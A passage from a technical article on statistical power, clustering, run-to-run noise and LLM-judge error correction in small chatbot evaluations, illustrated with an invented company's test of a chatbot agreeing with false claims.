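Miller's version of the formula is for paired data. With one reply per prompt, it multiplies (1.96 + 0.84)² by the variance of the paired differences and divides by the squared improvement. For a fall from 30% to 10% with no correlation between versions, it gives 59 prompts, slightly below the 62 above because it uses the same standard error for both parts of the calculation. With as much correlation as in the 9-and-1 pattern, it gives 42. In Miller's own example, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions, but that figure repeats the error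 about the size of the saving and should be about 727.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on real results. He compared every pair of five similarly sized language models from a public leaderboard on four benchmarks, making 40 comparisons in all. At the median, an unpaired analysis needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's derivation assumes a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance.

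The paper's main proposal is a *resolution ratio*, the number of items tested divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark has too few items to resolve a gap of that size. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of the 40 comparisons and, on a second benchmark with 12,032 questions, for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. On the first leaderboard, every gap of two points or less was unresolved and every gap above five points was resolved, so the problem there was telling similar models apart.

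A comparable ratio for the company is 40/62, or about 0.65. At that ratio, a second test of the same size would have a substantial chance of missing the improvement, even if the true improvement were exactly as large as the observed one. Kotawala says that such a ratio neither overturns a significant result nor proves two systems equal, and for a single comparison it carries no more information than the p-value.

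*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) raised concerns about underpowered tests in language processing before today's chatbots existed. According to the summary in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), it found that many standard test sets were too small to detect the effects that papers claimed. Chandrahas's paper introduces software that runs paired tests and power calculations from a table of scores, and reanalyses published scores for nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The method was conservative because only overall scores were public, which made pairing impossible. These benchmarks are hundreds of times larger than the company's test, but the gaps between models are around one percentage point. A few dozen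 exchanges can be enough to detect a real gap that is much larger.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A small test with low power can miss a real improvement. Less obviously, when it does find a significant difference, it usually overestimates the size of that difference. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error.

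Suppose the company's new instructions really lowered the failure rate from 30% to 20%. With 40 exchanges per version, the observed reduction has to be about 19 points to be significant on the ordinary test. A result showing the true reduction of 10 points would not be significant, so a result can pass the test only if chance exaggerates the reduction by about 9 points or more.

The result is statistically significant about 18% of the time. In those cases, the observed reduction averages about 24 points, and a typical result would show the failure rate falling from 38% to 14%. The company would announce a relative reduction of roughly 63%, almost twice the true 33%, even though it had followed the usual rules and its p-value was correct. With 293 exchanges per version, significant results would show an average reduction of about 11 points, close to the true 10.

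The exaggeration comes from selection. A company that committed to publishing its result regardless of the outcome would avoid this bias, because results that were too low would appear as often as results that were too high. But companies rarely announce that a change had no detectable effect, so a reader who sees only the announcement should assume some selection took place. Trying several changes, or testing the same one repeatedly, makes the selection stronger. The simplest remedy is to run a fresh test of the chosen version and report only the new figure, since luck in the earlier test can't inflate it.

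The company's 67% could still be accurate, since the same data would be more likely after a true fall from 30% to 10% than after one from 30% to 20%. But how likely each explanation is also depends on how often changes to instructions work that well. If most achieve little, a result that barely reaches significance in a small test is more likely to be a modest improvement that chance made look larger.

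### When a few dozen exchanges are enough

Many practitioners would find these sample sizes excessive for everyday work. *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that a team can start with very few examples, "say 5", and add more over time. A conference talk posted by AI Engineer (2026) says that a reference set needn't be large at first. Anthropic also advises starting small, but says that more mature systems may need larger and harder evaluations to detect smaller effects.

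Proponents of small evaluations argue that waiting for a perfect one has drawbacks too. A team without any test relies on impressions, and early in development the faults it is fixing are often so severe that a handful of examples will expose them. If a chatbot fails on all five test messages before a change and on none of the five after it, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.008. That is ample reason to keep the change, but five passes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too* describes its own quick evaluations as partial and noisy, and as a complement to human judgement.

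The case for small samples is much stronger when the data themselves show a large effect. Suppose that a chatbot fails in 22 of 30 exchanges before a change and in 2 of 30 after it. The relative reduction is 91%, with a log interval from about 65% to 98%, and Fisher's test gives a p-value below one in a million. Even at the low end of the interval, failures fell by well over half, so the team needs neither hundreds of exchanges nor a prior assumption that the effect is large.

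This is surprising at first, because the test has fewer exchanges than the company's and its estimate of the logarithm of the ratio is less precise, with a standard error of 0.69 instead of 0.53. But the observed effect is so much larger that the extra uncertainty does not matter. Such a large drop was possible because the chatbot failed most of the time at the start.

A reduction should count as large only if it is still large at the lower end of its interval. If large means at least a halving, a drop from 22 failures in 30 to 2 in 30 easily qualifies. A drop from 12 in 40 to 4 in 40 is far from qualifying, because the interval for that reduction starts at 5%.

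With a baseline of 12 failures in 40 exchanges, the company's test could have shown that the failure rate had halved only if the later result was close to perfect. If 2 of the 40 later exchanges had failed, the company could have announced an 83% reduction, but the interval would have run from about 30% to 96%, which includes reductions of less than half.

Showing that the failure rate fell by a large amount takes many more exchanges than showing that it fell at all. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, about 62 exchanges per version give an 80% chance of showing that the rate fell, but an 80% chance of showing that it at least halved takes about 540 per version. A company that wants to claim a large improvement should plan for the larger sample, unless the original problem is so severe that the improvement would be unmistakable in a small one.

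## Exchanges that are not independent and results that change from run to run

The company's 40 exchanges came from eight conversations, so they are not independent. A chatbot writes each reply with the whole dialogue so far as its input, so if its second reply agreed with a false claim, agreeing again in the third is the consistent way to continue. The five exchanges in each conversation also share a topic and a user, so a topic that causes a failure in the first exchange is likely to cause one in the fifth. Five failures in one conversation therefore provide less information about the true failure rate than five failures in five different conversations.

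### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the scores within a conversation are. It is 0 if two exchanges from the same conversation are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if every exchange in a conversation gets the same score. Suppose each score has variance v and each conversation has m exchanges. The variance of the number of failures in a conversation is the sum of the m separate variances and the covariances between exchanges:

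mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the exchanges were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which also multiplies the variance of the failure rate. Dividing the number of exchanges by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent exchanges that would be equally informative.

With five exchanges per conversation and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The company's 40 exchanges then count as about 18 independent ones, and every standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, or 1.48. The p-value for the difference between the two rates rises from 0.025 in the ordinary test to about 0.13. The interval for the relative reduction in failures, originally 5% to 88%, now runs from a 57% increase to a 93% reduction.

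| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective exchanges per version | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 29 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 18 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 | 0.32 |

The result stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.08, so even a slight resemblance between exchanges is enough to undo it.

Based on real benchmarks, 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for ρ, though none of these benchmarks consists of conversations. Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for grouping on three tests with related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the allowance made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Those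 factors imply ρ values of very roughly 0.5 and 0.1.

Failures can also be negatively correlated. If a simulated user drops the subject as soon as the chatbot agrees, one failure makes the next less likely and the design effect falls below 1. This seems unlikely in a test whose users keep pressing the same false claim.

Dependence also raises the number of exchanges a company should plan for. If exchanges are independent, the company needs about 62 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 10%. With a design effect of 2.2, it needs about 136 per version, or 28 conversations of five exchanges. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate at least halved, the same design effect raises the number needed per version from 540 exchanges to nearly 1,200.

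### The clustered standard error

The company can also estimate the effect of dependence from its own data. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error* for questions that come in related groups. If F is the number of failures in a conversation, m its number of exchanges, r the overall failure rate and n the total number of exchanges, then

SE = √(Σ(F − mr)²) / n

where the sum runs over conversations. Each term is the square of how far a conversation's failures lie above or below the number expected for its length. When failures pile up in a few conversations, these gaps are wide and the standard error is large. Miller writes the formula as the textbook variance plus a term for each pair of exchanges in the same group, which comes to almost exactly the same thing. For paired data, the same calculation applies to the differences between the two versions' scores.

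Suppose the company's eight baseline conversations contained 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 failures. The clustered standard error of the 30% failure rate is then 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 from the textbook formula. If the same 12 failures had been distributed as 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the clustered standard error would be 7.9 points. A company should therefore publish the number of failures in each conversation.

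Suppose also that three of the four failures after the change occurred in one conversation and the fourth in another, with none in the other six. The clustered standard error of the 10% rate is then 7.1 percentage points instead of 4.7, and the test for a difference gives a p-value of about 0.12, close to the result for an assumed ρ of 0.3.

### Why eight conversations are too few for the formula

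The clustered formula estimates the variation between conversations from only eight totals, so the estimate is unreliable. It also tends to be too low, because the formula measures the totals against their own average instead of the true one. The usual corrections are to divide by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared gaps, and to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.36, which comes from a distribution that allows for a poorly estimated spread. Together they widen the interval for a single failure rate by about 29%. The corrected interval still has zero width if no conversation contains a failure.

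Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered formula on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items. Each group of questions had its own success rate, which varied around the model's overall rate. In the small datasets, both the textbook and the clustered intervals fell short of their stated coverage, while intervals from a Bayesian method reached it at every size. The Bayesian method works like their method for paired data, except that each simulated combination consists of an overall rate and an amount of variation between groups.

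This was a severe test of the clustered formula, because the settings imply an average ρ of about 0.6, twice the value assumed for the company. As in the simulation of single rates, the Bayesian method also had the advantage of a prior that matched the simulated data. Eight conversations contain little information about how much failure rates vary between conversations, so the company's Bayesian interval would depend noticeably on the prior. The simulation is still a good reason not to trust a clustered interval from so few conversations.

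A simpler remedy is to give each conversation a single score and compare the eight baseline scores with the eight scores under the new instructions. The score can be the number of failures, which the company can compare with a t-test or by reshuffling. Reshuffling works because, if the new instructions had no effect, any eight of the 16 conversations could equally well have been the baseline. Of the 12,870 ways to choose eight, 2,790 produce a gap in total failures at least as wide as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.22. Alternatively, the company can count a conversation as failed if it contains any failure, as in Tang and colleagues' test.

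| Analysis of the invented pattern | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test, 40 exchanges against 40 | 0.025 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.12 |
| t-test on failures per conversation | 0.16 |
| Reshuffling whole conversations | 0.22 |
| Fisher's test, 5 of 8 conversations with any failure against 2 of 8 | 0.31 |

Counting only whether a conversation failed discards information, because four failures then count the same as one. With eight conversations per version, a drop from four failing conversations to none would not be significant under Fisher's test; the company would need a drop from five to none. The number of failures per conversation is therefore the better score here, unless a single failure would do users the full harm. But every analysis in the table that accounts for the grouping of exchanges into conversations gives a p-value well above 0.05. If the company's failures had followed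 this pattern, the company would not have shown that the failure rate fell at all.

### Where the variation comes from

The failure rate can differ from one evaluation to the next because of the choice of scenarios and the wording of the model's replies. It can also differ because a simulated user takes the conversation in a different direction or because the judge's scores vary. If the change being tested involves training the model, repeating the training would also produce a slightly different model.

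Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's random choices. *Data noise* comes from testing one set of questions instead of another equally good set, and *prediction noise* comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot fails in scenario i with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p̄. For one result per scenario, the variance splits into two parts:

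p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. A chatbot with a 30% failure rate could fail 30% of the time in every scenario, in which case all the variance is prediction variance. It could also fail every time in 30% of the scenarios and never in the rest, in which case all the variance is data variance. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two runs of each scenario.

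Averaging K runs of each scenario divides the prediction variance by K but doesn't change the data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with a single run, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because only adding questions reduces the remaining variance. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. The runs for each scenario should be averaged first, and the standard error calculated from those averages.

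Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, takes less computation than repeating runs but may not reduce the total noise. Wang tried this on a programming benchmark and found that data noise rose as prediction noise fell, leaving the total about the same. Miller gives an example in which lowering the temperature triples the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. Lowering the temperature also changes the chatbot's behaviour, so a company whose product runs at a high temperature would be testing a chatbot that behaves differently from its product.

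Repeated runs are especially useful in paired comparisons, where pairing has already removed much of the data noise. The remaining data noise comes from questions on which one version gains more than the other. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than this remaining data noise when comparing language models on mathematics and programming tests. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, two typical models that each solve about half of the tasks must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison of single answers to be significant. Averaging enough repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

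Repeating an evaluation makes small differences easier to detect but does not make them larger. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each question in a set correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough runs, this one-point difference becomes statistically significant.

### Repeated runs on mathematics tests

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on competition mathematics tests, changing only the random seed that determines the model's choice of words. One test had 30 problems and another had 40, about the size of the company's evaluation. The researchers report spreads of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs and recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

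They also rechecked published improvements under uniform conditions, with ten runs on each of the smallest tests. The reported gains for OpenRS, a set of models made by further training a small DeepSeek model, were 10% to 15%. On the 30-problem test, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three OpenRS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, averaged 37.0% and kept a significant advantage across benchmarks. Most gains from training on worked solutions also held up, and some were very large. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on the 30-problem test, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from. A small test can therefore detect a large gain, but a single run is poor evidence that the gain is real.

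Running the same problems ten times doesn't show whether a result would hold on different problems. Another model, FastCuRL, led the original by 7.6 points on the 2024 edition of the 30-problem test but by only 4.7 on the 2025 edition, where Hochlehnert and colleagues no longer found a significant gain. They interpret this as overfitting to the older problems. One model's average on the 2024 test also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so a company comparing two versions should run both on the same hardware and software.

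### Repeated runs of conversations

In conversation tests, the overall score can be stable even when individual results change from run to run. Huang and colleagues ran 565 chat tasks three times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each task tested whether the model kept to an assigned persona while its chat partner tried to draw it away. On average, Sol passed 71.9% of the tasks and Luna passed 60.1%. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.7 percentage points for Sol and 0.4 for Luna.

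Agreement on individual tasks was much weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.46 for Sol and 0.47 for Luna, so the result changed between two runs on roughly one task in four or five. The totals barely moved because hundreds of changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

A small test has too few conversations for this to happen. With the same instability, the pass rate over eight conversations would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between runs, even if the scenarios stayed the same.

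For pass/fail results with a steady overall pass rate, kappa is also approximately the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Slightly more than half of the variance in these chat tasks therefore came from differences between runs of the same task, and a second run of each task would have reduced the total variance by about 27%. This variation between runs combines the randomness of the model, its conversational partner and the judge, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

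In *RAG-DIVE*, Brehme, Schmid and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how much a simulated user's questions vary between runs. They tested a chatbot that answers questions by looking up documents, and had a language model play a user asking about each of 100 Wikipedia articles. Across five runs with the same articles, only 39% of the opening questions were distinct in meaning, compared with 99% of the questions by the fifth exchange. The later exchanges of a repeated scenario therefore test the chatbot on new material.

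The researchers then ran the full set of 100 five-exchange conversations ten times without changing the chatbot. No standard deviation exceeded 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they concluded that the results were stable. This is right in absolute terms, but the rates of rare failures varied widely in relative terms. The judge found that the chatbot had lost information from earlier in the conversation in 6% of conversations in one run and 12% in another. The share of correct answers ranged from 94% to 98%, so the error rate ranged from about 2% to about 6%.

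A company that got the worst run before a change and the best run after it could report a 67% reduction in errors even if the change did nothing. Those two runs are the extremes of ten, and two runs picked at random would usually differ less. But each run contained about 500 answers, more than ten times as many as either of the company's sets.

### Variation between training runs

The invented company only rewrote its chatbot's instructions. Retraining a model would add another source of variation, because training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples.

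Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Its average scores on a Greek test of mathematics, common sense and logic were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The highest and lowest scores differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect they had previously attributed to better data or a better training method. They estimated the sampling error from the choice of test questions at about ±3.4 points. The model always chose its most likely next word during testing, so random word choice cannot explain the gap.

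Three runs are too few to measure this variation well, and most of it came from one poor run. In that run, the model failed to answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The developers calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per method to detect their largest effect reliably, which was more than their budget allowed. However, the training produced its intended behaviour, reasoning in Greek, in all three runs.

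Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company that says its new chatbot fails less often than the old one is comparing two particular models and can test both without retraining either. If the company instead says its training method reduces failures, each trained model is only one example of what the method produces, so a thousand conversations with one model are still evidence from a single training run.

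### How to spend a fixed number of exchanges

A team that can afford only a certain number of exchanges has to choose between more scenarios, more runs of each scenario and longer conversations. Let ρ again be the correlation between exchanges in one conversation, and let ρₛ be the correlation between exchanges in different runs of the same scenario. With K runs per scenario and m exchanges per run, the design effect becomes

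1 + (m − 1)ρ + (K − 1)mρₛ

The table shows what 40 exchanges are worth if ρ is 0.3 and ρₛ is 0.15, both of which are assumptions.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Exchanges per run | Effective exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

New scenarios are the best use of the budget for estimating a single failure rate, because extending the conversations brings quickly diminishing returns. Eight conversations, however long, provide no more information than 8/0.3, or about 27, independent exchanges. This limit assumes that distant exchanges are as alike as neighbouring ones. If the resemblance fades over a long conversation, the later exchanges add more information.

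The most precise design in the table tests only the chatbot's first reply, so it is useless for many purposes. For example, it would have missed GPT-5.6 Terra's late failures in Tang and colleagues' stereotype test. The length of the conversations should match the claim, even if that makes the results less precise. A company that wants to say its chatbot resists persistent pressure needs to test it in conversations long enough to apply that pressure.

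Once the length is fixed, the choice is between adding scenarios and adding runs. Scenarios that need an expert author are expensive, while another run needs only computation and scoring. Repeated runs are also more informative when both versions face the same scenarios, because ρₛ then describes how much the *improvement* varies from one scenario to another. If the new instructions help equally in every scenario, ρₛ is zero and two runs of four scenarios are as informative as one run of eight. Wang's results suggest that this variation is often small in mathematics and programming. It may well be larger in conversation, since ChatGPT-5's advantage over its predecessor in Kirgis and colleagues' test mostly disappeared in intellectual discussions.

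A sensible first step is a pilot that runs each scenario twice on each version. If the improvement varies more between scenarios than between runs of the same scenario, the remaining budget should go to new scenarios. If it varies just as much between runs, and the existing scenarios already cover the situations in the claim, repeating them is a reasonable way to save the work of writing new ones.

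## Errors of the model judge and how to correct for them

The calculations so far assume that the judge is never wrong. Real judges sometimes change their verdict when they score the same reply again, and they also make some of the same mistakes every time. Scoring more exchanges averages out only the random errors.

### Verdicts that change on a second pass

A judge's output varies from run to run, like any other model's. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models score the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of short chatbot dialogues, even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Judges were much more consistent in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which scored conversations with a prompt from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Repeated scores had a kappa between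 0.886 and 0.969, close to perfect agreement. Differences in scoring criteria probably explain part of the gap, since *Rating Roulette* also found that a judge could be reliable on a text's coherence and unreliable on its fluency.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A low temperature does not protect against changes made by the model's provider. Scale, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, says the results of identical evaluations of a student-assistant chatbot shifted by 10% to 15% from one day to the next, and partly blames such changes. A company comparing two versions should therefore have the judge score both sets in one session, in mixed order, even if it already has scores for the old version.

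This noise is modest in large samples. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These widths are about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in its ranking, but far smaller than the invented company's drop from 30% to 10%.

With pass/fail scores, however, even random mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a judge reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. When most replies are acceptable, it will turn more passes into failures than failures into passes, so true failure rates of 30% and 10% would appear on average as 32% and 14%. A true reduction of 67% would look like 56%. Testing more exchanges would bring the measured rates closer to 32% and 14%, not to the true rates. Scoring each reply several times and taking the majority verdict would remove most of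 these mistakes, as long as they really are random.

### Mistakes in a consistent direction

Many of a model judge's errors are systematic, so averaging repeated scores makes the result more precise but does not correct it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges scored essays consistently but inaccurately, each with its own bias. Changing the temperature affected how much the scores varied but barely affected their average harshness.

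Length is one source of consistent error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. The best-known bias of older judges, a preference based on the order of two replies, had almost disappeared, but the sentiment of a text and appeals to authority still swayed the judges. The direction of the length bias varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred replies padded with filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter reply. These studies mostly had judges compare replies, so the size of the effect may differ for a judge that scores one reply at a time. A team can check its own judge by adding harmless filler to some replies and counting how many verdicts change.

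Judges may also favour replies from their own model or its relatives. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may score its own replies higher when they are in fact better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *Play Favorites* (2025) allowed for quality and still found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own replies, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families raised their own family's win rate by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with the other judges, and a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) hid the models' names when judging medical answers, which removed only about 8% of the bias.

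For the company, length is probably the bigger worry. Both versions of its chatbot run on the same model, so any favouritism should affect the two failure rates in roughly the same way, but new instructions can easily make replies longer, shorter or more confident.

Studies of sensitive conversations show that a model judge can be too lenient in one test and too strict in another. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), judges flagged only 77.4% to 84.9% of the ratings that clinicians had agreed showed a high potential for harm. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), judges gave systematically higher marks than human scorers across 1,000 conversations. But in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which used 100 dialogues between a client and a simulated counsellor, the judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful replies. Its overall agreement with human scorers was only 77.9%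 to 86.8%, so it must have been less accurate on the acceptable replies.

### Correcting a failure rate

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can work back to the true rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If p is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share p × sensitivity of all exchanges correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. The observed rate is the sum:

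observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works only if the denominator is above zero, meaning that the judge flags a larger share of failures than of acceptable replies.

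Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The denominator is then 0.80, so the corrected failure rate is 0.25/0.80, or about 31%, before the change and 0.05/0.80, or about 6%, after it. The relative reduction rises from 67% to 80% because false alarms make up a larger share of the second count. Of the four failures the judge marked after the change, about two would be acceptable replies.

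| Expected count in 40 exchanges | Before | After, same judge errors | After, sensitivity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| True failures flagged | 10.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Total flagged | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| True failure rate | 31% | 6% | 25% |

In the last column, the judge detects only a quarter of the failures after the instructions change. This could happen if the new instructions call for tact and the chatbot now adds many polite qualifications when it agrees with false claims. The second rate is then 0.05/0.20, or 25%, and the reduction shrinks from 80% to 20%. The judge's scores are 12 of 40 and then 4 of 40 in both cases, so the company could not tell from them which case it was in.

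### Why unequal errors are the main danger

An imperfect judge does limited damage if its error rates are the same for both versions. Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the false-alarm term and leaves

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The multiplier lies between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, so on average the judge understates the absolute reduction. It can't create a reduction where there is none or make a deterioration look like an improvement. Only false alarms distort the relative reduction, because a judge that misses the same share of failures in both sets leaves their ratio unchanged.

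None of this holds if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions of the chatbot. If the company's chatbot had not improved at all and still failed 31% of the time, a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.21 would by itself produce the entire reported improvement. Testing more exchanges would only make this false result more statistically significant.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on 717 biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 75% of Gemma's.

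Correcting the scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind. The interval ran from 49 to 19 points behind, far from the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

The judge was unusually poor at this task. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, against 0.80 for the invented judge, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error. The problem persisted with better judges. On mathematics questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67, the two models were practically tied, but scores from both of Fiedler's judges still put Gemma significantly behind, with or without the shared correction. J did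 not differ significantly between the models on these questions, so a company can't justify using one set of error rates for both versions merely because it found no significant difference.

### How many human scores the correction needs

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a team needs a *calibration set* of exchanges that both humans and the judge have scored. The number of true failures in the set matters more than its total size, because only true failures provide information about sensitivity.

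Suppose the judge catches 8 of 10 known failures. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a Wilson interval from about 49% to 94%. If the company made this check separately for each version, and specificity were exactly 0.95, the reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on where each version's sensitivity fell in that interval, before allowing for any sampling error in the failure rates. Even ten failures may be hard to find. If the new version truly fails 6% of the time, humans would have to read about 160 of its replies to find ten, and the company collected only 40.

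An imprecise estimate of specificity is just as much of a problem when failures are rare. A judge that passes 19 of 20 acceptable replies has an estimated specificity of 95%, with an interval from about 76% to 99%. If the true specificity were 90%, false alarms alone would produce about four failures in the second set, which is the number observed, and the corrected rate would be zero. Below 90%, the formula gives a negative rate.

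Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that takes this uncertainty into account. If p is the corrected failure rate and r the observed one, the variance of p is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of exchanges in the test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true failures and acceptable replies in the calibration set. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the others come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. The published interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, for the same reason that Wilson's does.

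In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, intervals from an imperfect judge's raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Correcting for the judge's errors widens the interval around each rate. If the company calibrated its judge on 20 failures and 20 acceptable replies, and the judge got 17 and 19 of them right, the interval would run from about 8% to 54% for the baseline and from 0% to 25% for the second rate. Uncertainty about specificity contributes more to the second interval than the choice of exchanges does, so testing thousands more exchanges with the same calibration set would narrow it only to a limited extent.

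Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of a practically unlimited test as correct. They say that an interval narrower than 10 points then takes about 200 human labels, split equally between correct and incorrect answers. This looks too low, since by their formula 200 labels give a width of about 13 points, and reaching 10 takes about 360. Labelling more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty can reduce the total, and they suggest a pilot of ten labels of each kind to find out which one does.

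Fiedler also warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable with small calibration sets, especially when J is low. He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with intervals, and weakening the claim if these look bad. Switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable result is not acceptable.

A company with few failures to study can at least check whether the judge misses failures written in the new version's style. Someone could confirm that the baseline's 12 flagged replies are failures, then rewrite them in that style. If the judge stops flagging them, its scores for the two versions aren't comparable. This test can reveal a large drop in the judge's sensitivity, but 12 replies are too few to measure the drop or rule out a smaller one.

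### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Humans score a random sample of the exchanges in the test, and the judge scores all of them. The judge's failure rate on the exchanges that humans did not score is a first estimate. On the sample that both scored, the average difference between the human and judge scores shows how far off the judge is. Adding the two gives the corrected rate:

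corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled exchanges + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled ones

with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0.

Suppose humans score 15 of the company's 40 exchanges from the new version. The judge flagged 2 of these 15 as failures, and the humans agree with both but find 2 more failures. On these exchanges, the judge understates the failure rate by 2/15, or 13.3 percentage points. It flagged 2 of the other 25 exchanges, or 8%, and adding the 13.3 points gives a corrected rate of 21.3%.

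The variance of this estimate is the variance of the judge's scores divided by the number of unlabelled exchanges, plus the variance of the differences divided by the number of labelled ones. If the judge is usually right, most differences are zero and the second term is small. Here the standard error is 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for the 15 human scores alone. The improvement is small because there are few extra exchanges and the judge missed half the failures in the sample.

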